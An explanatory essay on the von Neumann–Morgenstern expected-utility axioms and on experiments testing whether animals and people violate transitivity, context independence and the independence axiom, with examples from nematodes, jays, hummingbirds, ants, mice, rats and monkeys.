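# Why evolved and biological agents depart from the expected-utility axioms

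## What do the expected-utility axioms require of a chooser?

Expected-utility theory is the standard mathematical account of consistent choice between risky options. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* gave it its modern form in the 1940s. The book proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions, called axioms, behaves as if they assigned a number to each possible outcome and chose the option with the highest average, weighted by probability. Economists built much of their work on risk and strategy on that result. Biologists later applied it to animals, which also make risky choices. For example, a bird that leaves a meagre but reliable patch of food for a richer one may find nothing there. Yet worms, insects, birds, rats, monkeys and people all violate some of the axioms or the consistency conditions that go with them.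 Why natural selection produced such choosers is an open question. One possible answer is that full consistency demands too much of a brain. To judge that answer or its rivals, we need to know exactly what the axioms require.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

In this theory, a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A coin toss that pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails is a lottery, and so is a sure $5, which has a probability of 1. *Decision Making under Risk*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, identifies two assumptions in this definition. The first is that the chooser cares only about the outcome, not about the random process that produced it. The second is that the chooser can work out the overall probability of each outcome when one gamble is nested inside another, which takes a little computation before any axiom applies.

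A preference is a relation between two lotteries, A and B, in which the chooser finds A at least as good as B. If the chooser also finds B at least as good as A, the chooser is indifferent. Otherwise, the preference for A is strict. A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. For the coin toss, it is ½u($10) + ½u($0).

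The completeness axiom requires that, for any two lotteries, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone with job offers in two cities may fail to meet this requirement. Raising one salary slightly can help distinguish indifference from the lack of a ranking. An indifferent applicant would take the better-paid job at once, while an applicant who has no ranking of the two may stay just as torn. Either applicant will eventually accept one job, so choosing does not establish completeness.

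Transitivity requires that whoever prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. If a person instead preferred water to tea, a trader could in principle charge them for swapping water for coffee, coffee for tea, and tea for water again, and then repeat the cycle. With completeness, transitivity yields a ranking of all the options from best to worst.

The continuity axiom rules out treating any outcome as infinitely better or worse than another. If a chooser prefers A to B and B to C, they must prefer some gamble between A and C to B, and must prefer B to some other gamble between A and C. For example, people who cross a busy road to collect a parcel today rather than tomorrow accept a minute chance of a terrible accident for a small gain. Someone who refused any chance of such an accident, however small the chance and whatever the gain, would violate the axiom.

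Independence concerns what happens when the same third lottery is mixed into both options. For any lotteries A, B and C and any probability a above zero, the chooser finds A at least as good as B exactly when

aA + (1 − a)C is at least as good as aB + (1 − a)C.

Under the independence axiom, a traveller who prefers a weekend in Lisbon to one in Rome should still buy the Lisbon ticket when a strike might ground all flights. If there is a strike, she stays at home whichever ticket she holds, and if there isn't, she has the same choice as before. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, calls independence the crucial axiom of the theory, and it is also the most disputed. The French economist Maurice Allais criticised it in 1952, arguing that it describes people's choices poorly and is unconvincing as a rule for how they should choose.

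### What the theorem proves

The proof constructs the utility function from choices, as a case with three outcomes shows. Suppose the outcomes are $4,000, $3,000 and nothing, and we assign a utility of 1 to $4,000 and 0 to nothing. An experimenter offers the chooser either $3,000 for sure or a probability t of winning $4,000, and raises t from 0 to 1. Independence ensures that a higher chance of the better prize is always an improvement, and continuity ensures that the chooser is indifferent at some value of t. Suppose that value is 0.85, so the utility of $3,000 is 0.85. Independence also allows the experimenter to replace $3,000 in any lottery with an 85% chance of $4,000. Every lottery over the three outcomes therefore reduces to a single probability of winning $4,000, which is the lottery's expected utility.

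Preferences that satisfy the axioms can be represented by the expected value of a utility function, and anyone who maximises the expected value of such a function satisfies the axioms. Peterson proves both directions in *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*. The function is unique except for its scale and origin, so multiplying all utilities by a positive number or adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, changes no preference. Other transformations change some preferences. Taking square roots in the example raises the utility of $3,000 from 0.85 to about 0.92 and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so the ranking of the sure sums stays the same. But a 90% chance of $4,000, which had a higher expected utility than a sure $3,000 (0.90 against 0.85), now has a lower one (0.90 against 0.92).

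The theorem does not specify what a chooser should like. *Rationality*, a textbook chapter on how economists use that word, observes that a person could prefer less money to more, or sums divisible by seven, and still be consistent. The theorem also does not describe how a chooser makes decisions. Okasha reports that orthodox theorists take a utility function to represent preferences, not to explain them. An insect could satisfy all four axioms by reflex, with no quantity in its nervous system that corresponds to utility. Anyone who attributes inconsistency to the effort of computing utilities must therefore add a claim about how the animal decides.

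### A pair of choices that no utility function fits

The common-ratio effect is a standard test of independence. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) illustrates it with a problem from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A subject chooses between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000, and also between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The second pair is the first with the chances of winning divided by four. The typical subject takes the sure $3,000 in the first choice and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second, though the effect appeared in only 59.4% of the 143 experimental designs that Blavatskyy and colleagues re-analysed.

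Suppose that some utility function fits both choices. Since its origin is free, set u(0) = 0. Taking the sure $3,000 means that

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000).

Taking the 20% chance of $4,000 means that

0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000),

and multiplying both sides by four gives

0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000).

The two conclusions contradict each other for any values of u(3,000) and u(4,000). Each scaled-down lottery is a one-in-four chance of playing the original lottery and a three-in-four chance of nothing. The independence axiom requires the subject's preference to stay the same when the same chance of nothing is mixed into both options, but the subject switched. The chooser with u(3,000) = 0.85 would take the $3,000 option both times, because its expected utility is higher in the first choice (0.85 against 0.80) and in the second (0.2125 against 0.20). Switching the other way, from the gamble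 on $4,000 to the better chance of $3,000, also violates the axiom.

The algebra assumes that winning nothing is the same outcome in both problems. *Why MEU?*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, questions that assumption for a closely related puzzle by Allais. Someone who gave up a guaranteed prize and won nothing may feel a frustration that someone who lost a long shot does not. If the person minds that feeling, it belongs in the description of the outcome, so the two "nothings" have different utilities and the contradiction disappears.

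Caution alone doesn't violate any axiom. The same chapter describes a person who prefers £100 for sure to a 20% chance of £1,000, although the gamble pays £200 on average. Let u(£0) = 0, u(£100) = 1 and u(£1,000) = 4. The gamble is then worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, less than the 1 of the sure sum, so taking the £100 maximises expected utility. The caution comes from a concave utility function, on which each further pound adds less utility than the last. Critics who follow Allais reply that such a curve need not reflect any dislike of risk. Okasha retells a story in which a professional gambler declines a coin toss for three copies of a book or none, and takes one copy for certain, because he loves risk but has no use for a second copy. An animal near the end of a good day's feeding may similarly have little use for more food, so its preference for a steady supply is not evidence of inconsistency.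 The usual common-ratio choices, however, contradict expected utility whatever the shape of the utility curve.

### Conditions on the menu

Experimenters who work with animals often test two conditions that concern the set of available options and don't involve gambles. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from the independence axiom, requires that adding a third option not reverse the preference between the original two. In the example from *Rationality*, a diner who has chosen fish over chicken should not switch to chicken on hearing that there is also a vegetarian dish. Regularity requires that adding an option never raise the probability of choosing one already there.

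Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, point out that neither condition implies the other. Suppose the diner orders fish on 60 visits out of 100 and chicken on 40. After the vegetarian dish is added, the counts become 30 for fish, 35 for chicken and 35 for the new dish. Chicken has overtaken fish, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, but neither old dish has gained, so regularity holds. If the counts had instead become 65, 20 and 15, fish would still lead chicken, but its share would have risen from 60 to 65, violating regularity.

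A chooser who always takes the top item of one fixed ranking meets both conditions but may still break the independence axiom, because a ranking of lotteries can be complete and transitive without ordering them by expected utility. A subject who makes the usual common-ratio choices may therefore have such a ranking. However, a diner who reliably switches from fish to chicken when a vegetarian dish is added has no fixed ranking of dishes, at least as the menu describes them.

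### Preferences from variable choices

People and animals offered the same pair of options twice often choose differently, so experimenters have to infer preferences from how often each option is chosen. They usually count A as preferred to B if the subject picks A more than half the time. Transitivity then becomes weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that a subject who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time.

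Random errors can make a chooser with transitive preferences appear to have cyclic ones. Suppose a monkey ranks A above B above C, but has a one-in-five chance of mistakenly taking the worse option on each choice, independently of the others. It meets each of the three pairs once. A cycle appears if only the choice between A and C goes wrong, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. A cycle in the other direction appears if only the choices between A and B and between B and C go wrong, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. In total, the monkey produces a cycle on 16% of its passes through the three pairs.

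Averaging over many trials removes that problem, but the averages can form a cycle even if the monkey never holds a cyclic preference. Suppose its tastes shift, so that it ranks the foods A-B-C on a third of days, B-C-A on another third and C-A-B on the rest. It will then choose A over B on two-thirds of days, B over C on two-thirds, and C over A on two-thirds. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober raised this objection in *Transitivity of Preferences*. They re-examined the data in which Tversky had reported intransitive choices in 1969, along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preference. A stricter test is to add up the three choice frequencies. Any transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the frequencies produced by any mixture of such rankings cannot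 add up to more than 2. Frequencies of 80% each, which add up to 2.4, would rule out shifting tastes as the whole explanation.

Birnbaum prefers to model the errors directly. *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency to test models of risky decision* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) assumes that a subject's true preferences stay fixed within a block of trials but may change between blocks, so reversals on the same pair within a block measure the error rate. Repeating the choices also helps distinguish errors from truly cyclic preferences. The error-prone monkey would show the same cycle on two successive passes less than 2% of the time, while a monkey with a truly cyclic preference and the same error rate would do so about 26% of the time. *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty* applied an error model of this kind to people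 facing choices designed to provoke cycles, and very few of them repeated an intransitive pattern. According to *Risky decision making*, recent attempts to replicate Tversky's result have also failed.

A low count of cycles does not prove that a subject ranks the options. A subject who chose by coin flip within each of the three pairs would produce a cycle only a quarter of the time. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) prove more general results of this sort and conclude that random procedures with no stable preference behind them can produce nearly transitive data.

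Error also affects choices in the common-ratio problem. For the chooser with u(3,000) = 0.85, the expected utility of the $3,000 option is 0.05 higher than the alternative's in the original pair, but only 0.0125 higher in the scaled-down pair. Blavatskyy and colleagues note that people may make more mistakes when the options are this close. If so, this chooser will err mostly in the scaled-down pair, and each such mistake will look like the classic violation. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* therefore distinguishes one person's pattern of choices from the common-ratio effect, which is a tendency across a group.

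### Consistency and reproduction

The axioms do not refer to survival or offspring. Biologists judge behaviour by fitness, defined so that the heritable type with the highest fitness spreads. In a large population under fluctuating conditions, fitness is the type's long-run growth rate. *The roots of rationality* restates the biologist Alex Kacelnik's distinction between three meanings of rational behaviour. Philosophers and psychologists call behaviour rational if the reasoning behind the decision was sound, economists if the choices are consistent with one another, and biologists if the behaviour serves fitness in the circumstances in which it evolved.

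Maximising utility is different from maximising fitness, although Okasha draws an analogy between them, in which utility is what rational agents try to maximise and fitness is what selection tries to maximise. A bird that always preferred the smaller heap of seeds would satisfy every axiom and starve. Another bird might choose the steady patch at noon and the risky patch at dusk, when only a large find will carry it through the night. If the outcomes are measured in seeds, the bird has reversed its preference between the same two lotteries. But the lotteries at dusk offer different chances of surviving until morning than they did at noon, so the reversal may be the fittest thing the bird can do.

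## Do animals choose as if from a single ranking?

A bird that turns to the risky patch at dusk may still rank its options consistently at any one moment, so a fair test of consistency compares choices made in the same condition. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* suits such a test because laboratory worms are genetically identical, grow up in identical conditions, and crawl towards smells and tastes associated with the bacteria they eat. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019), Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues placed 100–200 worms at a time in the middle of a dish, with one attractive chemical at two opposite edges and another at the other two. After at least an hour, they counted the worms at each edge.

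### How one smell reverses a preference between two others

Most of the worms' choices were orderly. The team tested 28 options (various doses of seven chemicals, plus a plain buffer) in all 378 possible pairs. In more than 85% of cases, the worms favoured the option that had attracted them more when paired with buffer. Among 243 trios of different chemicals with enough data to classify, only 3% formed a full cycle.

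One cycle held up over 14 days of experiments. The worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. Like shifting tastes, differences between worms could produce such a cycle even if each worm had a consistent ranking. To check, the team retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. If those worms ranked the two odours differently from the rest, they should have made the same choice again. Instead, they significantly preferred diacetyl.

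The worms also changed their preference between two odours when a third was added. With isoamyl alcohol, diacetyl and buffer in the three thirds of a dish, about twice as many worms chose isoamyl alcohol as diacetyl. When trimethylthiazole replaced the buffer, about twice as many chose diacetyl as isoamyl alcohol, although only around 10% chose trimethylthiazole itself. This reversal violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Diacetyl's share of all the worms also rose above half, which violates regularity.

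To find out why, Iwanir and colleagues spread one odour evenly through the dish and watched how worms responded to another. A moderate background of diacetyl made worms avoid trimethylthiazole, which normally attracts them, but a background of trimethylthiazole did not change their attraction to diacetyl. This explains how worms could choose trimethylthiazole over isoamyl alcohol but still choose diacetyl over trimethylthiazole, since diacetyl makes trimethylthiazole repellent to them.

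The interference occurs in a pair of sensory neurons called AWA, which respond to both odours, apparently through separate receptors. Activity in these neurons drives the worm towards the source of a smell. Other neurons drive it weakly away from trimethylthiazole, but AWA normally outweighs them. When diacetyl binds to its own receptor on AWA, the neurons respond less to trimethylthiazole and the worm avoids it. Experiments on mutants support this account: worms without working AWA neurons avoided trimethylthiazole even when diacetyl was absent, and worms that lacked only the diacetyl receptor stayed attracted to trimethylthiazole when diacetyl was present. The reversal on the three-way menu probably has a similar cause, because trimethylthiazole altered the worms' response to isoamyl alcohol but not to diacetyl. However, the team did not record from neurons for trimethylthiazole and isoamyl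 alcohol.

These choices could be consistent if the worm ranks mixtures of odours rather than single odours. A worm crawling towards isoamyl alcohol through air laced with trimethylthiazole smells a mixture of the two. But such a ranking would have to list every combination separately, and knowing how the worm ranks two odours would no longer tell us what it will do when a third is present. The result also suggests that sharing neurons between signals, which lets the worm manage with fewer, makes its choices less consistent. Violations of transitivity were more common in trios made up only of odours, which often share sensory neurons, than in trios that included a taste. The experiments did not measure how much of a burden it would be for a worm to keep the signals apart, and the concentrations may differ from those that worms meet in nature.

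### Slime moulds, honeybees and grey jays

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* has no neurons, yet Latty and Beekman found that its preference between foods of different quality changes when other foods are added. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* likens this result to the effects of added options on people. But *Physarum* consistently takes the better of two options that differ in a single attribute, such as nutrient concentration, temperature or light, according to *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime-mould research. Since an organism without a brain can choose inconsistently, the resources that nervous tissue requires can't be the whole explanation for inconsistency, though the resources needed to process information more generally might be.

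Shafir found that some honeybees had intransitive preferences among artificial flowers that differed in nectar volume and in the length of the tube leading to the nectar. In *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, Shafir, Waite and Smith then added a third, unattractive option to a pair. Both honeybees and gray jays shifted towards whichever of the original two options was more like the third.

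Waite also tested for cycles in twelve wild grey jays in Ontario, which store food for the winter. Each bird collected raisins by hopping into one of two wire-mesh tubes, and a raisin deeper in the tube presumably seemed more dangerous to fetch. The options were one raisin at 28 cm, two at 42 cm and three at 56 cm, and each jay made 50 choices between each pair. On average, the jays took one raisin over two 71% of the time and two over three 82% of the time. A jay with a single ranking should therefore have clearly preferred one raisin to three, but the jays took the one raisin only 48% of the time.

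This violates a demanding condition called strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the preference for the top option over the bottom one to be at least as strong as the stronger of the two intermediate preferences. Here that means at least 82%, which no bird reached. It is less clear whether the jays had truly cyclic preferences. As the previous section explained, shifting tastes can't make the three choice frequencies around a cycle sum to more than 2. The jays' averages sum to 0.71 + 0.82 + 0.52 = 2.05, but with only twelve birds, an excess of 0.05 could easily be chance. Three of the birds chose the three raisins over the one significantly more than half the time, but none of those results remains significant after correcting for twelve tests.

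The jays' behaviour fits a simple rule of taking the nearer food unless the farther tube offers a lot more. Under this rule, a jay would not go 14 cm deeper for one extra raisin but might go 28 cm deeper for two. Some models of optimal foraging also predict choices like these, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the birds made mistakes.

### Hummingbirds and house-hunting ants

Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002), in *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, borrowed a test from consumer research. Sixteen wild rufous hummingbirds in Alberta fed from a plate of 18 small wells, with coloured rings showing what each well held. In one treatment, the birds chose between a small, sweet option (15 microlitres of 40% sugar solution) and a large, weaker one (45 microlitres at 30%). The other treatment added a decoy (10 microlitres at 35%), which was worse than the small, sweet option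 in both volume and sweetness but sweeter than the large one. People tend to choose an option more often when a decoy like this, worse than it in both respects, is added.

The hummingbirds did the opposite, preferring the large flower over the small sweet one more strongly when the decoy was present. Seven of the sixteen birds violated regularity, six of them by giving the large flower a bigger share of all their visits after the decoy was added.

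Many models of choice assume that each option has a fixed value and that an animal chooses it with a probability equal to its value divided by the total value on offer. If two flowers had values of 3 and 2, a bird would choose them 60% and 40% of the time. Adding a third flower with a value of 1 would lower those shares to 50% and 33%, but their ratio would still be 3 to 2. No set of fixed values can reproduce the hummingbirds' shift under this rule, and Bateson and colleagues concluded that the birds judge flowers relative to one another. But the birds ranked the three flowers in the same order in both treatments, with the large one first and the decoy last, so a single ranking still describes which flowers they liked better, even though the strength of those preferences depended on which flowers were on offer.

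A colony of *Temnothorax* ants choosing a new nest faces the same problem as a lone ant choosing one. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* reports that Sasaki and Pratt found decoys sway individual ants but not colonies. Individuals also make worse decisions when there are many options. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, call this choice overload, and colonies are less prone to it.

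Colonies probably avoid these problems because no ant in them has to compare nests. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a model in which each scout inspects a nest and recruits nestmates to it if it meets the scout's threshold, or keeps searching if it doesn't. The better nest meets more scouts' thresholds, so it gathers recruits faster. A scout that has seen only one nest can't be influenced by a decoy it has never visited. Decision times also support this explanation. A lone ant takes longer to move when two nests are similar than when they differ, as we'd expect if it were comparing them, whereas a colony moves faster when they are similar.

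If this account is right, ants that are each susceptible to decoys can choose consistently as a colony by dividing up the evaluation, so consistency does not require more sophisticated individuals. Colonies may not always be immune to decoys, since *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* claims this only for some situations.

### Animals that pass the tests

In one study, fruit flies chose mates almost as if from a single ranking. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, put single males with two females from different inbred lines and recorded which female mated. They tested all 45 pairings of ten lines, with 10 to 20 males per pairing. Of the 120 possible trios of lines, 95% were transitive in two runs with one strain of males, and 99% were with an unrelated strain. Random choices would have made about 75% transitive. The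 order also held when the males were blind or could not detect certain chemicals on the females' bodies.

Each male chose only once, however, so the ranking describes the population rather than individual males. It also depends partly on the females, because some lines accepted males sooner and those lines tended to win. If the first female to accept usually mates, these differences in speed would create a ranking even if the males had none. Two checks suggest that the males contributed too. After a statistical correction for the females' receptiveness, 88% of trios were still transitive. Males were also offered pairs of decapitated females, which could not respond. In four of the five pairings tested, they tended to spend more time near the female from the line that had won with live females.

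The ranking was also useful to the males because higher-ranked lines produced more offspring, although this relationship appeared only after the team excluded one fertile but unpopular line. Strong stochastic transitivity failed in 43–53% of trios. So although the order of preference was almost perfectly transitive, its strength often didn't fit the simplest model of fixed values.

*Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* (Rivalan, Winter and Nachev, 2017) reports a much more thorough test of individuals. Fifteen mice with implanted identification tags lived in cages with four water dispensers that could read the tags. In one experiment the dispensers differed in drop size (22, 19, 14 or 6 microlitres), and in another they differed in the chance of giving a drop (80%, 70%, 50% or 20%). A mouse averaged 585 visits in an 18-hour session, and the researchers discarded the first 250 to allow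 for learning. Two dispensers gave the better rewards, which were the ones being compared, and the other two gave either nothing or a poorer reward.

The mice did not significantly violate transitivity, independence of irrelevant alternatives or regularity. In the comparison where the poorest option came closest to changing the preference between the other two, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 8.5% of the time (p = 0.085). Fifteen mice may be too few to reveal a small effect, but they showed no sign of reversals like the worms'.

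The mice's task was also easier than most of the others. Their options differed in only one respect at a time, and any animal that prefers more water to less already has a consistent ranking of drop sizes. The jays had to trade food against danger, and the hummingbirds volume against sweetness. Rivalan and colleagues note that, with one exception, earlier violations had appeared only when options differed in more than one respect. The worms and slime moulds fit this pattern. When Iwanir and colleagues offered worms two doses of the same chemical, the worms always preferred the stronger one. The mouse study therefore shows that animals can hold a stable ranking along one dimension, but it didn't test how mice choose when they have to trade one good against another.

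### Hunger as a confound

A diner may prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. We wouldn't call her inconsistent, because she was hungry at the start and full at the end. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) uses this example to question many of the animal experiments. An experimenter can tell a person what the options are, but an animal has to learn about them by trying them. If one menu includes a poor option, animals trained on it may end up hungrier than animals trained on another menu. Any difference in their preferences could then come from hunger rather than from the menu itself.

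Experimenters tested the idea on starlings. The birds chose between a larger meal after a longer delay and a smaller meal after a shorter one. Both offered the same amount of food per second of delay, but trials were separated by a fixed one-minute pause, so the larger meal yielded more food over a whole session. The experimenters also used two decoys, both worse than either main option. One decoy supplied more food overall than the other, so birds trained with it would be better fed.

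In the first experiment, the experimenters gave the birds extra food instead of decoys, to imitate each decoy's effect on their intake. The birds preferred the larger meal more strongly when they had received less food, so hunger alone was enough to shift the preference. This is probably because a poorly fed bird loses more by taking the smaller meal.

The experimenters then trained two groups of six birds with the decoys. In one group, the decoys were allowed to affect how much the birds ate, and preferences shifted in the direction expected from hunger, though the main comparison fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). In the other group, extra food cancelled the difference in intake, and the shift disappeared (p = 0.68). Having the decoy available during the choice itself made no detectable difference in either group. With only six birds per group, the experiment could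 have missed a modest effect of the decoy, so it is better evidence that hunger can produce what looks like a context effect than that starlings have no context effects.

The hummingbird result is the most vulnerable to this objection. The large flower yielded 92 joules per second, the small sweet one 82 and the decoy 60. Birds that made about a fifth of their visits to the decoy probably took in energy more slowly, which would give them more reason to favour the large flower, the richest of the three. Its share did rise. Hunger would explain why the birds' choices shifted in the opposite direction from those of people faced with a similar decoy. Bateson and colleagues did not try to equalise the birds' intake, so their data can't show whether hunger caused the shift.

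Schuck-Paim and colleagues make the same argument about another jay experiment. Some jays first chose between one raisin and three at the same depth, while others chose between two identical single raisins. The second group was then more willing to go deep into a tube for three raisins. By that point the first group had collected about 62 raisins and the second only 25, so the second group may have taken the greater risk because its stores were smaller. But Nevai et al. (2007) found that jays became more willing to accept danger for food after receiving extra food, the opposite of what this explanation requires. Nevai et al. developed a model in which an animal's reserves could account for even that result. If reserves can shift preferences in either direction, a critic can attribute almost any result to hunger after the fact. The explanation can be tested only by controlling the animals'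 intake.

Several findings are much harder to explain this way. The worms had all gone without food for the same short period, different worms faced different menus, and a chemical at each odour source paralysed them when they arrived. They therefore could not have become hungrier on one menu than on another. The ants were choosing nests, not food. Waite's test for cycles in jays only partly rules out this explanation. He used every order of the three pairs equally often, so the earlier pairs could not have biased the averages in one direction, but a jay still accumulated more raisins during some pairs than during others.

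Experimenters can also use a phantom decoy, an option that the animal perceives but can't obtain. It provides no food, so it can't directly change how much the animal eats. In *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, Jarvis and colleagues (2026) report the first evidence that such decoys influence the choices of free-ranging animals in natural surroundings. If other groups replicate the result, hunger will explain less of the evidence for context effects than the starling experiment suggested.

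### Cycles in human choice

Hunger is less of a worry in human experiments because people can read a description of a gamble instead of learning about it through hundreds of meals. The main difficulty is random variation. In 1969, Tversky reported intransitive choices between gambles and proposed an additive difference model of how they could arise. In this model, a person compares two options one attribute at a time, gives each difference a weight that need not be proportional to its size, and adds up the weights.

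Suppose a person chooses between pairs of three gambles, A, B and C, each offering a better chance of winning but a smaller prize than the one before. If a one-step advantage counts for 2 in the chance of winning and 1 in the prize, the person chooses B over A and C over B. If a two-step advantage counts for 3 in the chance of winning and 4 in the prize, the same person chooses A over C, so the choices form a cycle. The jays' choices fit the same scheme, with safety in place of the chance of winning and raisins in place of the prize.

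Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 and argued that transitive preferences with random errors could have produced them. Regenwetter and colleagues later argued that shifting tastes could also have done so. In the 2010s, Butler and Pogrebna reported cycles that passed the stricter test for shifting tastes, and Birnbaum replied that shifting tastes and errors together could explain them.

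*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023), a University of Zurich working paper, uses response times to try to distinguish nontransitive preferences from random noise in people's choices. People choose faster when they strongly prefer one option than when they are almost indifferent. The method assumes that a person's leaning on each occasion is a stable preference plus random noise that averages zero, and that a stronger leaning produces a faster choice. Choice frequencies alone can mislead. Someone who leans slightly towards A on 60% of occasions and very strongly towards B on the other 40% will choose A more often, even though the average leaning favours B. Response times can reveal this because the choices of B will be quicker.

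The method therefore requires more than a majority of choices before it counts A as preferred to B. At every moment after the options appear, the person must have chosen A by that time on at least as many occasions as B. In symbols, for every time t,

p(A) × F_A(t) ≥ p(B) × F_B(t),

where p(A) is the frequency with which the person chooses A, and F_A(t) is the fraction of those choices made by time t. Fast choices come from strong leanings, so this condition means that leanings towards A above any given strength are at least as common as leanings towards B above that strength. The average leaning must then favour A, or at worst be zero.

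We can apply this method to the monkey from the previous section, whose tastes shifted between the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. On the days when it chose A over B, A was only one place ahead, but on the remaining days B was two places ahead. If the places are evenly spaced in value, the monkey's quickest choices will favour B, so the method will not show a preference for A. The same holds for the other two pairs, so the apparent cycle disappears. More generally, if every option has a utility, the average leaning between A and C is the sum of the average leanings between A and B and between B and C, so they can't favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

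Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments in which people chose repeatedly between gambles with a single prize. In the first, 60 people made 960 choices each. In the second, 30 people made 200 choices each in a brain scanner. The response times were clear enough to establish every preference in 21% of the possible cycles in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Of those cycles, 19% in the first experiment and 14% in the second were intransitive, so proven violations make up roughly 4% of all possible cycles in the first and 6–8% in the second.

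A simpler analysis in a revised version of the paper supports the result. If errors caused most of the cycles, most cycles should contain at least one slow, difficult choice. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that every choice was fast in 54% of the apparent violations in the first experiment and 90% of those in the second.

They conclude that no model combining transitive preferences with noise can explain these cycles. That conclusion depends on the assumptions that noise averages zero and that response speed reflects only how strongly a person leans toward an option at that moment. If people also answered faster whenever they spotted a large prize, for example, speed would be a less reliable guide to preference. The theorem also applies to a person's true distribution of response times, but the scanner experiment provided at most 20 choices for each pair, divided between the two options.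 Some of the established cycles could therefore be due to sampling error.

In the most common cycles, people accepted a series of small cuts in the prize, each for a slightly better chance of winning, and then gave up a large part of that chance to get the big prize back. Tversky's model predicts this pattern. The jays behaved similarly when they refused to go one small step deeper for one extra raisin, but went deeper for two extra raisins about half the time.

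## Do animals and people break the independence axiom?

Even an animal with one consistent ranking may break the independence axiom, because mixing the same third lottery into both options may change its preference between them. It is the axiom that requires a chooser to weight each outcome's utility by its probability. Testing it on animals is slow, since a rat can learn only from experience that a lever gives a reward 20% of the time.

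### Rats and the common-ratio effect

People typically switch from a safer option to a riskier one when the chances of winning are scaled down. Economists call this the common-ratio effect, an Allais-type violation of the independence axiom. In 1985, the economists Raymond Battalio, John Kagel and Don MacDonald reported that rats choosing between uncertain food rewards broke the axiom in the same direction. *Tests of 'fanning out' of indifference curves* (Battalio, Kagel and MacDonald, 1990) found the effect again when rats chose between losses, and also in people who faced real losses. *Animals' Choices over Uncertain Outcomes* (MacDonald, Kagel and Battalio, 1991) reported further Allais-type violations in rats.

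The resemblance between rats and people goes a little further than that one effect. The economist Mark Machina had proposed that agents become more cautious as the lotteries on offer get better, a hypothesis called fanning out. It would explain the common-ratio effect, because agents would protect a prize they could have for certain but gamble when they had only long shots. But Battalio and colleagues found that when the choices involved losses, the hypothesis failed for both rats and people in the same region, where the worst outcome was likely.

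The rats in the 1991 study also broke a weaker condition called betweenness. Under this condition, if a rat prefers A to B, a 50–50 gamble between them should be no better than A and no worse than B. Independence implies this. For example, the gamble can't be worse than B because, with B as the third lottery, mixing B into A must be at least as good as mixing B into B, which is just B. Some alternatives to expected utility give up independence but keep betweenness, so they can't account for these rats' choices either.

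One objection is that rats may not have learned the odds properly. If a lever gives a reward on 20% of presses, about five in six runs of 20 presses will yield two to six rewards. A rat would therefore need far more than 20 presses to distinguish it from a lever that gives a reward on 25% of presses, and the common-ratio test depends on differences of about that size.

### Monkeys pass the continuity test

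Wolfram Schultz's laboratory at the University of Cambridge reduced this problem by giving rhesus macaques much more practice. The monkeys chose between two pictures on a screen. In the main version of the task, the height of a horizontal bar showed the amount of juice and its length the probability of getting it. Each monkey had more than 10,000 training trials before the tests began.

In *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues (2021) first tested continuity, using much the same procedure used to build a utility function from choices. For example, A could be 0.5 ml of juice, B a sure 0.25 ml and C nothing. The experimenters offered a monkey B or a gamble between A and C, and varied the probability of winning A from 10% to 90%. The monkey mostly took the sure juice when the probability was low and mostly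 gambled when it was high. The probability at which it chose each option half the time measured B's value to the monkey on a scale from C to A.

All four monkeys had such a point, as the axiom requires, for every trio of rewards tested, and it moved in a sensible way. For example, when the sure reward increased from 0.25 to 0.35 ml, the monkeys needed a higher probability of winning before they would gamble. The result also held for two monkeys when B was itself a gamble. None of the monkeys followed the rule of always going for the largest possible reward and considering probability only to break ties. A monkey following that rule would have failed the test, taking even a 10% chance of 0.5 ml over a sure 0.25 ml.

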